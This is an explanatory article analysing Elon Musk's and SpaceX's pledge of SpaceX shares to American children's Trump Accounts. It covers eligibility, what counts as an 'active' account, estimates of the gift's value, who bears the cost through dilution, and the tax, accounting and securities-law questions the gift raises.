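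Families can lose track of a share, especially when they move. State laws on unclaimed property often require companies to hand over an owner's stock to the state after several years without contact, and some states then sell it, which would put a toddler's forgotten share at clear risk. The Treasury, by contrast, can match children to their Social Security numbers and already has an account open for nearly all of them.

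## Which children will receive shares

Nearly 70 million American children had a Trump Account in early December 2026, but parents had probably claimed only about 10 million of them. SpaceX has not explained what it means by an "active" account, which will determine whether the other roughly 60 million children get a share. The published rules allow gifts to unclaimed accounts, so SpaceX could include those children.

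### Who can have an account

The 2020 census counted 73.1 million people under 18 in the United States. Estimates of the pledge's cost use either that figure or about 72 million (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids*).

Slightly fewer children can have a Trump Account, because of the age and Social Security number requirements. The number must be valid for employment, according to *Who is an eligible child for a Trump Investment Account?*, a help page from the tax-software company FreeTaxUSA. An ITIN, the tax number for people who can't get a Social Security number, is not enough. Neither is an ATIN, a temporary number for a child whose adoption is not yet final.

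The Social Security number rule mainly excludes children who are in the country without legal status, probably a million or more. Children born in the United States to parents without legal status can qualify, since they are citizens and can get numbers. Lawful immigrants can qualify too, because citizenship is required only for the federal $1,000.

The age rule excludes 17-year-olds who will turn 18 before the year ends. A girl whose 18th birthday fell in November 2026 could not have an account, although she was still 17 when the Treasury opened them on 1 October. Roughly a million children were in her position, about a quarter of one year's births.

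Together these rules explain most of the gap between 72 or 73 million children and nearly 70 million accounts. Newborns still waiting for a Social Security number probably explain a few hundred thousand more. *The IRS Just Changed the Rules for Trump Accounts* (Rios, 2026) reports the Treasury's estimate that its rules reach about 73 million children in 44 million families. That is practically everyone under 18, so the estimate looks more like a rough population figure than a count of eligible children.

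| Count | Number | Children who drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| US residents under 18 | 72 to 73 million | None |
| Eligible for an account | Probably 70 to 71 million | Those without a valid Social Security number, or who turn 18 by the end of the year |
| Accounts opened | Nearly 70 million | Mostly newborns whom the Treasury has not yet enrolled |
| Accounts claimed | Probably about 10 million in early December | Those whose parent or guardian has not completed the steps in the app |

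The groups in the middle rows do not match up exactly. For example, the IRS's two conditions do not mention residence, so an American child living abroad may have an account without being in the census count.

### The rumor about Democratic governors

After the November announcement, a rumor spread that children in 24 states with Democratic governors would not get SpaceX shares. Crosscheck's *Did Musk Pledge SpaceX Shares to Every American Child?* (2026) rated the rumor misleading. Trump Accounts are a federal program, and governors cannot exclude children in their states. The Treasury says it has opened an account for every eligible child with a valid Social Security number, according to Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026).

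The rumor may come from a different part of the same 2025 law, a tax credit for donations to private scholarships, which does require each state to opt in. Donors to Trump Accounts can also choose to give only in certain states, but SpaceX has not done so. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado and a critic of Trump, has urged parents to consider the accounts despite their political disagreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Critic Jared Polis Urges Parents To Put Politics Aside* (2026).

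### How automatic enrollment works

When families had to request accounts, sign-ups slowed after the early rush. The total rose from 7 million on 29 July (Bramwell, 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*) to only 8 million by 7 October (Chase, 2026, *Here's how you can claim Trump Account on behalf of your child*). At that pace, the program would have needed more than a decade to reach everyone.

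The Treasury had called automatic enrollment impractical. Its September regulations made it workable by letting the department open accounts through a master group trust, a single legal structure that covers many accounts. Rios explains that this lets the Treasury enroll children without revealing anyone's tax return information.

The effect was immediate. Tronco (2026), in *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*, put the total at nearly 70 million by 12 October, more than 60 million of them auto-enrolled. (Chase has Trump adding more than 70 million accounts to the existing 8 million, which would be more accounts than there are children.)

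In July, the Social Security Administration (2026) announced a separate process for enrolling newborns when their parents apply for a Social Security number, which hospitals usually handle along with the birth registration. According to *Social Security Admin to Fast Track Trump Account Enrollment for Eligible Kids* (2026), the updated form is to include "the automatic creation of a Trump Account".

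### How a parent claims an account

Claiming gives an adult control of an account that already exists. According to the IRS, the adult uses the Trump Accounts app to verify their own identity and their authority to manage the child's account, and then to "claim and activate" it. They need the child's legal name, date of birth and Social Security number, all of which must match Social Security records.

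Families can claim an account that the Treasury opened without filing Form 4547, but they will miss the federal $1,000 unless they also file the form.

Not every child lives with a parent who can open an account. In March the Treasury proposed an order of priority for who may open one on a child's behalf, starting with a legal guardian, then a parent, an adult sibling and a grandparent. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Proposes First Operational Rules for ‘Trump Accounts’* describes this as a way to avoid looking into each family's circumstances. For foster children, a state official may manage a related account, the Fostering the Future Account, according to the federal child welfare agency ACF. A foster child whose state agency is slow could still be among the last to have an account claimed for them.

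Parents have also had trouble with the app. On Sunday 29 November, Michael Dell posted that most of the accounts he and his wife had funded were still unclaimed. Parents rushed to the app and met login and verification errors, according to Raw Story's *Trump Accounts for kids turn into 'comedy of errors'* (2026). The phrase "comedy of errors" came from one user, whom Vaillancourt (2026) quoted the next day in *Trump's Much-Hyped Cash Giveaway Descends Into Chaos*.

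### How many parents have claimed

In the first week after automatic enrollment, parents claimed only 164,000 of the 60 million new accounts, according to Tiarsmith, or fewer than three in every thousand.

Claims surged around Thanksgiving, just after SpaceX announced its part of the gift. On 1 December, the White House said parents had claimed nearly 1 million accounts in the previous five days, according to EconoTimes. On 6 December, Gerstner gave his figure of 3 million in seven days, about eighteen times the number in the first week of October. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. Gerstner campaigned for the accounts and is not a neutral source, though he may well have access to good data.

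Neither the White House nor the Treasury appears to have published a running total of claimed accounts. Dell came nearest to supplying one. Arcand (2026), in *Michael Dell Just Dropped a Staggering New Trump Accounts Number*, reports Dell as revealing that 90% of Trump Accounts were unclaimed. If that is right, parents had claimed about 7 million by 29 November, and Gerstner's 3 million would bring the total to about 10 million:

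70 million × 10% + 3 million = 10 million

That is only a rough estimate. Raw Story understood Dell to mean only the accounts he and his wife had funded, and if so, his percentage is weak evidence about the rest. But 7 million is also consistent with the 8 million accounts that families had requested by October, since they may never have activated some of them. If they had activated them all, the total in early December would be closer to 12 million. Either way, parents had claimed about one account in six or seven.

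About 1.7 million children had received the $1,000 federal deposit by early December, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to the Wall Street Journal calculation quoted in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026). The proportion of eligible children whose parents had claimed an account was probably higher, because the deposit requires a separate request. Still, one SpaceX share is a smaller incentive than the deposit. It is worth only about $130, and parents of older children cannot also collect the $1,000.

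Many parents may not know about Trump Accounts. In a September survey by Commonwealth, a nonprofit that works on household finances, 55% of eligible parents had heard of them and 5% had opened one. Rios describes the surveyed families as having low to moderate incomes. If the shares go only to claimed accounts, the children who miss out may well be poorer than average.

### What "currently active" could mean

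SpaceX's phrase could cover every opened account, or only those that a parent has claimed. The difference is about 60 million children.

The best evidence for including every opened account is the Dells' gift. By 7 October, they had delivered $2.6 billion to more than 10 million children, according to Tiarsmith. Families had requested only about 8 million accounts by then, for children of all ages and in all areas, and had claimed very few of the new ones. So at least 2 million of the children must have received the Dells' money in unclaimed accounts, and probably many more did. By 1 December, more than 27 million accounts held money, well over twice the likely number of claimed accounts.

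Several articles nevertheless tell parents that an unclaimed account cannot receive a gift. Rios writes that no money moves until a parent claims the account, and Tiarsmith writes that most children cannot receive donated shares because their accounts are unclaimed. Faisal states without a source that only claimed accounts qualify, but also says that SpaceX has not defined "active". The Dell figures show that donations do not always require a claimed account.

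According to EconoTimes, the Treasury says an adult must claim an auto-enrolled account to manage it, to let relatives and employers contribute, and to receive the federal $1,000. The list does not include gifts from charities, which is consistent with the fact that none of the permitted classes is based on whether an account has been claimed.

The case that "currently active" means claimed accounts rests mostly on language. The IRS tells parents to "claim and activate" an account, which suggests that an unclaimed one is inactive. This usage goes back at least to June, when families who had filed the form were being emailed instructions to "activate the account", according to GetYourRefund's *After you file the IRS form* (2026). Musk's advice on 6 December to claim a child's account also makes more sense if claiming affects who gets a share. The words "currently active" would seem unnecessary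 if SpaceX meant every account.

None of this is conclusive. Trump said in July that more than 7 million accounts were "already active", as AP's *Millions have signed up for Trump Accounts* (2026) reported, and the administration gave the same number for accounts opened. He may have been using "active" and "opened" interchangeably, and SpaceX's lawyers may have done so too. Musk could also have had other reasons to encourage claims, since parents can't see the share in an account they haven't claimed.

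Nobody at SpaceX or the Treasury has suggested it, but "active" could also mean an account with money in it, as it sometimes does at a bank. That definition would cover about 27 million children and leave out many older ones who have received nothing so far.

SpaceX seems somewhat more likely to mean every opened account. The existing rules already allow such a gift, and it comes much closer to Musk's repeated promise to all American children. It is also easier to carry out, because the number of opened accounts changes slowly, while parents were claiming about 400,000 more accounts each day in early December. But neither SpaceX nor the Treasury had confirmed any reading by 8 December, and on 7 December The News International described the number of qualifying accounts as unclear. It makes sense for parents to claim the account, since doing so is free and covers the child under any of these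 readings.

### How much a claiming step would cut the gift's reach

Earlier programs give some idea of how many families would take part if SpaceX required them to claim the shares. The cleanest evidence comes from SEED for Oklahoma Kids, an experiment that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis began with the state of Oklahoma in 2007. They recruited about 2,700 families with newborns and randomly assigned half of them to receive a college savings account containing $1,000. The state opened these accounts automatically, and one of the 1,358 families refused.

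Automatic opening gave nearly every family in the treatment group an account. The researchers also offered these families $100 to open a second account, where parents could deposit their own savings, but only about 16% did so in the first few years. In the comparison group, which received neither the automatic account nor the offer, about 1% opened one.

The 16% is close to the likely share of Trump Accounts that parents had claimed by early December, but it is not a direct forecast for the program. Oklahoma parents had to apply for an extra account when their child already had one, which is more work for less reward than claiming an existing account with a gift in it.

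Another American program suggests that enrollment could be higher. The Alfond Grant, which gives babies in Maine $500 toward college, originally required parents to sign up. Enrollment under that system was about 40% according to EconoTimes, which cites the Federal Register, and about 50% according to Rios.

Britain's Child Trust Funds did better still. The government sent a voucher, usually for £250, to the parents of nearly every child born between September 2002 and the start of January 2011. Parents had a year to open an account with it before the tax authority opened one for them. They opened about 72% of the 6.3 million accounts themselves. A paper voucher with the child's name on it was probably harder to overlook than an app.

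Applied to 70 million Trump Accounts, these rates would give very different results:

| Program | Share of families that acted | Equivalent number of Trump Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| SEED for Oklahoma Kids, second account | About 16% | 11 million |
| Alfond Grant, when parents had to sign up | 40% to 50% | 28 to 35 million |
| Child Trust Fund vouchers | About 72% | 50 million |

Even the British rate would leave 20 million children without a share. Only about two months had passed since automatic enrollment, so a December deadline would probably produce a result near the bottom of the table, and a June deadline would probably produce a higher one.

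Child Trust Funds also show that money can go unclaimed even when every child gets an account automatically. The children gain control of the money at 18, but many have never heard of it or don't know which company holds it. In 2024, about 670,000 young adults had not claimed their accounts, roughly a quarter of all accounts whose owners had turned 18. The unclaimed accounts held about £2,200 each on average. If SpaceX includes unclaimed Trump Accounts, some of its shares could also go unclaimed in the 2030s and 2040s.

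### Late claims, newborns and 17-year-olds

If every opened account qualifies, a late claim doesn't matter much, because the parent will find the share later. SpaceX's cutoff date matters a great deal if only claimed accounts qualify. A count on 25 November would exclude the 3 million accounts that parents claimed in the week to 6 December, many of them presumably in the hope of a share.

Newborns could miss out under either reading. About 10,000 babies are born in the United States each day, and the Treasury can't open an account for a baby who doesn't have a Social Security number. Parents often wait a few weeks for the number, so a baby born in early December may not have an account when SpaceX makes its list. That child could still be in time for Musk's share in June 2027, as could the nearly 2 million babies likely to be born in the meantime.

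The oldest children, born in 2009, can receive the company's part of the gift if it arrives in December, but probably not Musk's part in June. Their growth period ends on 31 December 2026, and the ordinary IRA rules that apply afterward provide no way to give stock to a whole class of children.

These children number about 4 million and have the most to lose from a delay. If the shares arrive in January instead of December, a 17-year-old born in 2009 might lose the share altogether unless SpaceX or the Treasury makes special arrangements, while a toddler would lose almost nothing.

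## What the gift is worth

The value of the gift depends on how many children receive shares, how many shares each child gets and the price of SpaceX stock on the day the shares move:

total value = recipients × shares per child × price on the transfer date

Musk and SpaceX promised a set number of shares, not a dollar amount, so the gift's value will change with the stock price until the transfer. After that, any gains or losses go to the children. SpaceX's portion is due in December 2026 and Musk's in June 2027, so the total will depend on the stock price at each transfer.

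At late-November prices, two shares for every opened Trump Account would be worth about $18 billion. If SpaceX gives shares only to accounts that parents have claimed, the total could be closer to $2.5 billion.

### Why the published estimates differ

In October there was only one share per child to value. Most reporters multiplied the number of children in the country by $146.03, the closing price on Friday 16 October, three days before Musk's pledge. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News used 73 million children:

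73 million × $146.03 ≈ $10.66 billion

Euronews' *Musk pledges SpaceX shares worth more than $10bn to US children* (2026) gives $10.7 billion, probably the same sum rounded up. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk plans to give SpaceX shares worth $10.5 billion* (2026) gives a lower figure because it uses around 72 million children. Burleigh (2026), in *Billionaire Elon Musk says he’ll give every kid in America shares*, gives no exact figure, only "over $10 billion".

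*Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) opens by valuing the gift at "roughly $11 billion", but its own calculation, based on just over 72 million children, comes to a little over $10.5 billion. Rounding up added almost half a billion dollars, as much as giving shares to three million more children would have.

The $10.8 billion figure in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026) seems to be based on a newer share price. That article appeared on the evening of 19 October, after a day's trading. *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (ABC News, 2026) put the price at about $150 that afternoon, and 72 million shares at $150 each are worth exactly $10.8 billion.

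By 25 November, when SpaceX added its own share, the price had fallen 13% to $127.44. Reuters' *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026) valued the two shares at "some $18 billion" for around 72 million children. Kanchwala, in *Elon Musk Pledges 2 SpaceX Shares To Every Child In America*, gives a more exact $18.35 billion, which matches this sum:

72 million × 2 × $127.44 ≈ $18.35 billion

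Lin also arrived at nearly $18 billion, but counted the nearly 70 million Trump Accounts instead of all children. This method is better because SpaceX promised its shares to accounts. For a full 70 million accounts, the total is $17.84 billion.

Adding a second share raised the value of the gift by about 75% rather than doubling it, because the share price had dropped in the meantime. For 72 million children, one share each was worth $10.5 billion in October, and two shares each were worth $18.35 billion in November.

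### If only some accounts qualify

These estimates assume that nearly every child will receive shares, which may be wrong because SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts count as "active". The table gives three scenarios for the number of recipients. Ten million is roughly the number of accounts that parents had claimed by early December. The number could reach thirty million if SpaceX required a claim but set a much later cutoff, and that is also close to the number of accounts that held any money. Seventy million covers every opened account.

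| Scenario | One share at $127.44 | One share at $146.03 | Two shares at $127.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million recipients | $1.27 billion | $1.46 billion | $2.55 billion |
| 30 million recipients | $3.82 billion | $4.38 billion | $7.65 billion |
| 70 million recipients | $8.92 billion | $10.22 billion | $17.84 billion |

The total depends far more on the number of recipients than on whether the October or November price is used. The higher price adds about 15% to any row, while moving from the bottom row to the top cuts the total by six-sevenths.

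If SpaceX donates fewer shares, Musk's contribution would shrink too, because he promised to match the number the company donates. Each account that SpaceX leaves out reduces the total by two shares, or about $255. Musk could keep his own contribution from shrinking by following his October wording and giving one share to each of the 72 million children. In the smallest scenario, his shares would then be worth $9.18 billion and the company's $1.27 billion, for a total of $10.45 billion.

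Lin calls the two-share gift the largest pledge to Trump Accounts so far, nearly triple the $6.25 billion from Michael and Susan Dell. Whether it will still be the largest once the shares arrive depends on the number of recipients:

$6.25 billion ÷ $254.88 per child ≈ 24.5 million children

With fewer recipients than that and a share price of $127.44, the Dells' total gift would be larger. A child who qualifies for both gifts would receive $250 from the Dells and about $255 in SpaceX stock.

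### SpaceX's share price since the listing

SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June. They closed their first day of trading at $161.11, up 19%, valuing the company at around $2.1 trillion, according to HNGN's *SpaceX rose 19% in its Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares peaked days later. The right-hand column below shows what one share for each of 70 million accounts would have cost at each price.

| Date in 2026 | Price | One share for 70 million accounts |
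|---|---|---|
| 11 June, IPO price | $135.00 | $9.45 billion |
| 12 June, first close | $161.11 | $11.28 billion |
| June peak | $225.64 | $15.79 billion |
| Lowest price up to 13 October | $104.83 | $7.34 billion |
| 16 October, last close before Musk's pledge | $146.03 | $10.22 billion |
| 25 November, close on the day of SpaceX's pledge | $127.44 | $8.92 billion |
| 4 December, close | About $132.01 | $9.24 billion |

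EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) gives a price of $134 shortly after 7 a.m. in New York on Monday 7 December, up 1.51% from Friday's close. This implies a closing price of about $132.01 on 4 December. At that price, two shares for each of 70 million accounts would be worth $18.48 billion.

The stock had already fallen from $137.17 to $134 that Monday morning. That $3.17 drop takes about $440 million off the value of 140 million shares.

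The stock was just as volatile in the two weeks before that. On 27 November it was up 6%, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Rise 6% as U.S. Trading Resumes After Thanksgiving* (2026), which linked the rise to renewed demand for AI stocks. On 4 December it fell more than 5% during the day, to $131.29. 金融界's *美股异动* (2026), a Chinese market report, connected the fall with a possible merger between SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's electric car company. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, had confirmed the day before that she was leading a committee to evaluate the deal, though the companies had not reached an agreement. If they merge before June, the terms could affect both the price of Musk's share and what it represents.

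Every total here uses the market price, which assumes the share can be sold at any time, but the children will have to wait up to five years to sell theirs. Appraisers usually put a lower value on stock that its owner cannot sell, so the gift is probably worth somewhat less to the children than the totals suggest. The restriction matters less for a young child whose family would have held the share for years anyway.

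### What a 20% move before June would do

After SpaceX delivers its half in December, only the size of Musk's half will still depend on the share price. Suppose 70 million accounts receive the company share at $127.44. If the price then falls 20% by June, to $101.95, Musk's half will be worth $7.14 billion instead of $8.92 billion, and the two halves will total $16.06 billion. If the price rises 20%, to $152.93, his half will be worth $10.70 billion and the total will be $19.63 billion.

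A 20% move therefore changes the total by only 10%, or about $1.8 billion. With 10 million recipients, the change would be about $250 million.

A move of that size would not be unusual for this stock. It rose 67% from the IPO price to its June peak, fell 54% to its low, and then gained 39% by the time Musk made his pledge. A 20% fall from $127.44 would take it below that low, and a 20% rise would leave it almost a third below the peak.

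Professional investors disagree by much more than 20% about what SpaceX is worth. When the company listed, Fortune (2026) reported that analysts at the research firm Morningstar considered it "significantly overvalued" and worth only $780 billion, because its technology was unproven and it needed so much capital. That is about $57 for each of today's 13.58 billion shares. By contrast, EconoTimes lists a 4 December report that the investment firm Bernstein was keeping its price target, a forecast of the share price, at $268.

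If both shares went to 70 million children, the gift would be worth about $8 billion at Morningstar's valuation and $37.5 billion at Bernstein's target. Neither figure is a prediction for June, but the gap between them is a good reason to treat the $18 billion as the gift's value at one day's share price.

### What a share every year would cost

Musk gave no details of his Thanksgiving promise of another share every year, so any estimate has to assume a number of recipients and a price. With 70 million recipients and a price fixed at $127.44, the cost would be:

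70 million × $127.44 ≈ $8.9 billion a year

Using all 72 million children raises that to about $9.2 billion, and using 10 million claimed accounts lowers it to about $1.3 billion. The number of recipients should stay fairly steady, since newborns roughly replace the children who turn 18.

The gifts to 70 million children would total about $89 billion over ten years if the share price stayed constant. If the price rose by 7% a year after the first gift, the ten gifts would total about $123 billion, with each valued on the day Musk made it.

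It is easier to judge whether he can afford the promise by counting shares, because a rising price would increase his fortune along with the cost. Ten years of gifts would take 700 million shares. The report of his holdings that Musk filed in June, as summarized by Inside the Suits, lists about 842 million Class A shares in his main trust. He could therefore give 70 million shares a year for twelve years without touching his Class B shares. After that he would have to buy more Class A stock or start converting Class B, and each converted share would cost him nine votes. (This ignores the shares he has already promised for June, which would use up one of the twelve years.)

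The portion of the company that one share represents can also change. Companies sometimes split their stock, replacing each share with several smaller ones. Tesla split its stock five for one in 2020 and three for one in 2022. If SpaceX split its stock five for one, a new share would be worth about a fifth as much as an old one, and Musk could keep the literal promise for about $1.8 billion a year. The same problem would arise with his June share if a split came first, unless he adjusted the number of shares.

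### How much of Musk's fortune this is

Musk bears the full cost of his own gift, and how much of the company's gift he bears depends on dilution. His gift of around 70 million shares is a small part of what he owns. Goswami put the October pledge at approximately 1% of his SpaceX holdings, while Inside the Suits put it at roughly 1.5%. Both divided about 72 million shares by his total holdings, but they evidently used different figures for that total.

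The 1.5% comes from the same June filing, which also lists nearly 3.79 billion Class B shares in Musk's main trust. Adding the Class A shares there and smaller amounts in other trusts, Inside the Suits counts about 4.8 billion:

72 million ÷ 4.8 billion = 1.5%

The 1% figure fits a larger count of Musk's shares, 6.4 billion, which gives 1.1%. In May, Ma (2026) cited that count from a calculation by the financial magazine Barron's, which valued the shares at $830 billion based on private trading. SpaceX's prospectus also lists up to 6.4 billion Class A shares for Musk, including shares from conversions.

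Conversions alone cannot explain the gap of 1.6 billion, because each Class B share becomes one Class A share. Most of the difference is probably stock awards that Musk receives in full only if he meets certain targets. If so, 1.5% is the better measure of the gift, because it compares the shares he is giving away with those he already owns outright, while the lower percentage also counts shares he might never earn.

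Either way, the percentage would fall to about 0.2% if Musk matched a company gift to only 10 million accounts. Someone with $100,000 in savings would give the same share of their money by donating $1,500 for the pledge to all children, or about $200 for the smaller gift.

At $127.44, Musk's 4.8 billion shares are worth about $612 billion. If he gave away 70 million of them, a rise of less than $2 in the share price would make his remaining shares worth as much as his whole holding was before the gift. The stock moved by more than that before the market opened on 7 December. Ordinary price swings affect his wealth far more than this pledge does. The Associated Press noted that the fall since June had turned him from a trillionaire back into a billionaire.

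### Compared with the money already in Trump Accounts

The gift is much larger relative to the accounts than to Musk's wealth. According to Lin, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in late November that deposits from all sources, including families and earlier donors, totaled more than $9 billion. The company share alone would add almost as much again if every opened account received one, and the two shares together would be worth nearly twice the existing deposits.

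SpaceX stock would then dominate a program that Congress built around broad index funds:

$17.84 billion ÷ ($17.84 billion + $9 billion) ≈ 66%

About two-thirds of the money in Trump Accounts would be in SpaceX stock. This rough estimate leaves out investment gains and anything families and other donors add by June. Under the 10-million scenario, SpaceX stock would make up about 22% of the total, and all of that stock would be in the accounts of one in seven children.

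## Who pays for the shares

SpaceX's shareholders will pay for the share the company gives, and Musk will pay for the one he gives. Musk is also the largest shareholder, so if both shares reach 70 million accounts, he will bear a little over 70% of the combined cost. Taxpayers may cover some of that cost through charitable deductions. How much depends partly on which charity handles the stock, and neither Musk nor SpaceX has named one.

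### How a free share costs the existing owners

When a company sells new shares, the money it receives makes up for existing shareholders owning a smaller fraction of it. If SpaceX sold 70 million shares at $127.44, each old share would be a smaller fraction of a company with $8.9 billion more in cash. In the giveaway, SpaceX issues new shares but receives no money for them, so the same total value is divided among more shares.

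The new shares would make up about half a percent of the company:

70 million ÷ (13.58 billion + 70 million) ≈ 0.51%

In theory, the share price would fall by the same percentage, from $127.44 to about $126.79. A holder of 1,000 shares worth $127,440 would keep them all, but their value would fall by about $650. If only 10 million accounts qualify, it would fall by about $94.

A 65-cent fall is too small to distinguish from this stock's normal movements. The stock rose 6% on the first trading day after the announcement. Randall (2026), in *SpaceX share issuance for kids complicates Tesla merger math*, treats the fund manager ARK's purchase of 37,788 shares as a sign of confidence despite the dilution, but this is weak evidence because the shares cost ARK less than $5 million.

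The gift is also small compared with the stock that SpaceX issues for business reasons. Between the IPO and 15 October, its share count grew by about 500 million. *Elon Musk can't sell a single SpaceX share for a year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX also chose to buy Cursor, an AI coding startup, for $60 billion in stock. At the November price, that is about 470 million shares, nearly seven times the gift, though SpaceX gets a company in return.

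The effect on votes is smaller still, because each Class B share has ten:

70 million ÷ 61.6 billion votes ≈ 0.11%

The gift would not threaten Musk's control of SpaceX. He had about 82% of the votes at the IPO and probably has about 86% now, because other holders have been converting Class B shares to Class A and losing nine votes on each. The gift would reduce his share of the vote by about a tenth of a percentage point.

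### Why Musk bears close to half of the company's gift

Lin points out that Musk is diluted like every other shareholder. He owns roughly 45% of SpaceX, so he loses about $4 billion of the company's $8.9 billion portion. The other shareholders together lose about $4.9 billion.

The 45% includes 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that SpaceX's June prospectus lists among Musk's holdings. He can already vote them, but he keeps them only if he meets performance targets and other conditions. If he misses every target and SpaceX cancels the restricted shares, his part of the cost falls to about 39%. The restricted shares, together with 350 million options, also explain the gap between the two counts of his holdings, 4.8 billion and 6.4 billion.

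Adding the share he gives personally produces the overall split for 70 million accounts:

| Who pays | Company share | Musk's share | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | $4.0 billion | $8.9 billion | $12.9 billion |
| All other shareholders | $4.9 billion | Nothing | $4.9 billion |

The figures use the November price and ignore taxes. Among the other shareholders, investment funds run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, held about 503 million shares at the IPO. The dilution would cost them about $330 million.

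Shotwell's gift is a larger fraction of her SpaceX holdings than Musk's is of his. She, her husband and their trusts owned about 12.7 million shares, so her gift of 2 million is nearly a sixth of the total. Musk would be giving about 1.5% of his.

### A large expense and no cash

American accounting rules generally require a company to record a donation as an expense at market value, even if it donates its own stock. The software companies Twilio and Okta have done this. SpaceX has not explained how it will account for the gift, but the usual method would produce an expense of about $8.9 billion for 70 million shares.

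The gift alone would add a loss of about 66 cents a share. By comparison, SpaceX's net loss for the whole second quarter was nine cents a share, or $541 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026).

The loss would look worse than it is, because SpaceX would record the expense alongside an equal increase in the capital from issuing stock, leaving its cash and net assets unchanged. Shareholders would bear the loss through dilution, so adding the $8.9 billion expense to the dilution would count the same loss twice.

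A company records the expense of an unconditional promise when it makes the promise, and that of a conditional one when the conditions are met. SpaceX says its plan depends on outside approvals, which suggests it would record the expense on the date of the transfer. If the transfer happens in December, the expense falls in the fourth quarter of 2026 either way. A delay into January could move it into 2027.

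The expense could delay SpaceX's entry into the S&P 500. Randall notes that a company needs 12 months of trading and positive net income under standard accounting rules to join the index. The income test covers the latest quarter and the latest four quarters combined. A charge of $8.9 billion in December would stay in the four-quarter total until SpaceX reported its results for the last quarter of 2027. J.P. Morgan had expected SpaceX to join no earlier than September 2027, and it thinks entry would lead index funds to buy about 10% of the shares available for trading. A delay would postpone that buying, which could hurt shareholders in addition to the dilution. But SpaceX was already losing money and might fail the income test even without the gift. J.P. Morgan also thinks the index committee could waive some requirements if SpaceX merges with Tesla.

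The new shares also matter to the merger talks, because in an all-stock deal the number of SpaceX shares exchanged for each Tesla share depends on what a SpaceX share is worth. Alexandra Merz, who runs the investor-services firm L&F, wrote that the committees negotiating for the two companies would take the new shares into account. The adjustment is simple once they know how many there are. If SpaceX issues 0.5% more shares for nothing, Tesla's holders need about 0.5% more SpaceX shares to receive the same value.

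### Whether SpaceX can deduct the gift

SpaceX could probably deduct the gift, but the deduction may not be worth much. The IRS has long let a company deduct the market value of its own stock that it gives to charity. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a full deduction for $8.9 billion would save SpaceX about $1.9 billion.

A company can deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income each year, though, and since 2026 it can't deduct gifts that fall within the first 1%. It can carry unused deductions forward for five years. SpaceX would need at least $89 billion of taxable income by the end of 2031 to use the whole deduction. It reported a loss of $4.9 billion for 2025 and can use past losses to reduce its future taxable income, so much of the deduction could expire unused.

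The charity must also be the real recipient of the gift, because tax law does not allow a deduction if a charity merely passes a gift to particular people the donor has picked. This is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for a gift to every child with an account. But SpaceX has not described the arrangement, and it did not mention tax in its release.

### What approval the company needs

Shareholders don't get a vote on issuing the shares. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law lets the board issue shares that the company's charter has already authorized. The charter authorizes 36.1 billion Class A shares, and only 8.25 billion existed in October. Existing holders don't have the right to buy new shares first, which protects shareholders from dilution in some companies. Nasdaq requires a shareholder vote on some share issues of at least 20% of the existing shares or votes, but 70 million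 shares are only about half of one percent.

Under Texas law, the company must receive something for its stock. Each share has a par value, a nominal minimum price, of a tenth of a cent. The total for 70 million shares is $70,000, which the charity or Musk could easily pay. The board could also count an intangible benefit to the company as payment, which Texas law allows, and courts rarely second-guess directors about the value of such a benefit.

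Directors may need to be more careful if Musk controls the charity. SpaceX said in the prospectus that its audit committee would review transactions worth more than $120,000 in which an executive or director has a material interest. A gift of company stock to Musk's foundation would seem to qualify, though a gift to an unconnected charity might not.

A shareholder who objected would have a hard time in court. Texas law presumes that directors of a listed company acted in good faith and in the company's interests. To win, a shareholder has to overcome that presumption and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. SpaceX's bylaws allow a suit on the company's behalf only from holders of at least 3% of the stock:

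13.58 billion × 3% × $127.44 ≈ $52 billion

At the IPO, only Musk and Gracias's funds held at least 3% of the shares. Other shareholders can combine their holdings to reach 3%, but a great many would have to join over a loss of 65 cents a share.

SpaceX apparently needed permission from Goldman Sachs to announce the giveaway. It had agreed with the banks running the IPO that for 180 days it would not issue new stock, or publicly disclose an intention to do so, without Goldman's consent. The exceptions include stock for employees and acquisitions, but not gifts. SpaceX announced the giveaway on day 167. Goldman may well have agreed in advance, and nothing suggests that it objected.

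### Whether the new shares need SEC registration

Companies must normally register stock with the SEC before offering it to the public, which means publishing a prospectus. The requirement applies to sales, which the Securities Act of 1933 defines as disposals "for value", so a real gift does not count as one.

Giving away stock can still count as selling it. In 1999 the SEC acted against several people and small companies that had given away shares online. Recipients paid no money, but they had to sign up on a website or bring in other users. The SEC considered this valuable, so it treated the giveaways as unregistered sales.

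This may give SpaceX's lawyers a reason to read "active" broadly. If every opened account receives a share, most families will have done nothing to get it. If parents must claim the account first, they have to provide personal information and verify their identity. But that information goes to a federal program, not to SpaceX, so the comparison with 1999 is weak. The gift probably falls outside the registration rule under either reading.

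Skipping registration could delay sales by the oldest children. Under an SEC rule summarized in SpaceX's prospectus, people who receive unregistered stock in a private transaction generally have to wait six months before selling it publicly. Most of the children will be waiting years anyway. But a teenager born in 2009 leaves the growth period on 31 December 2026, and the rule could prevent a sale until about June 2027. SpaceX could avoid this delay by registering the shares, but it had filed nothing about them by late November.

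### Should shareholders be paying at all?

Musk alone would have paid for the October pledge. When SpaceX, which he controls, added its own contribution, its other shareholders took on a cost of up to $4.9 billion without having a say. SpaceX had warned investors in its prospectus that it might issue more stock, but its examples were raising capital, buying companies and paying employees.

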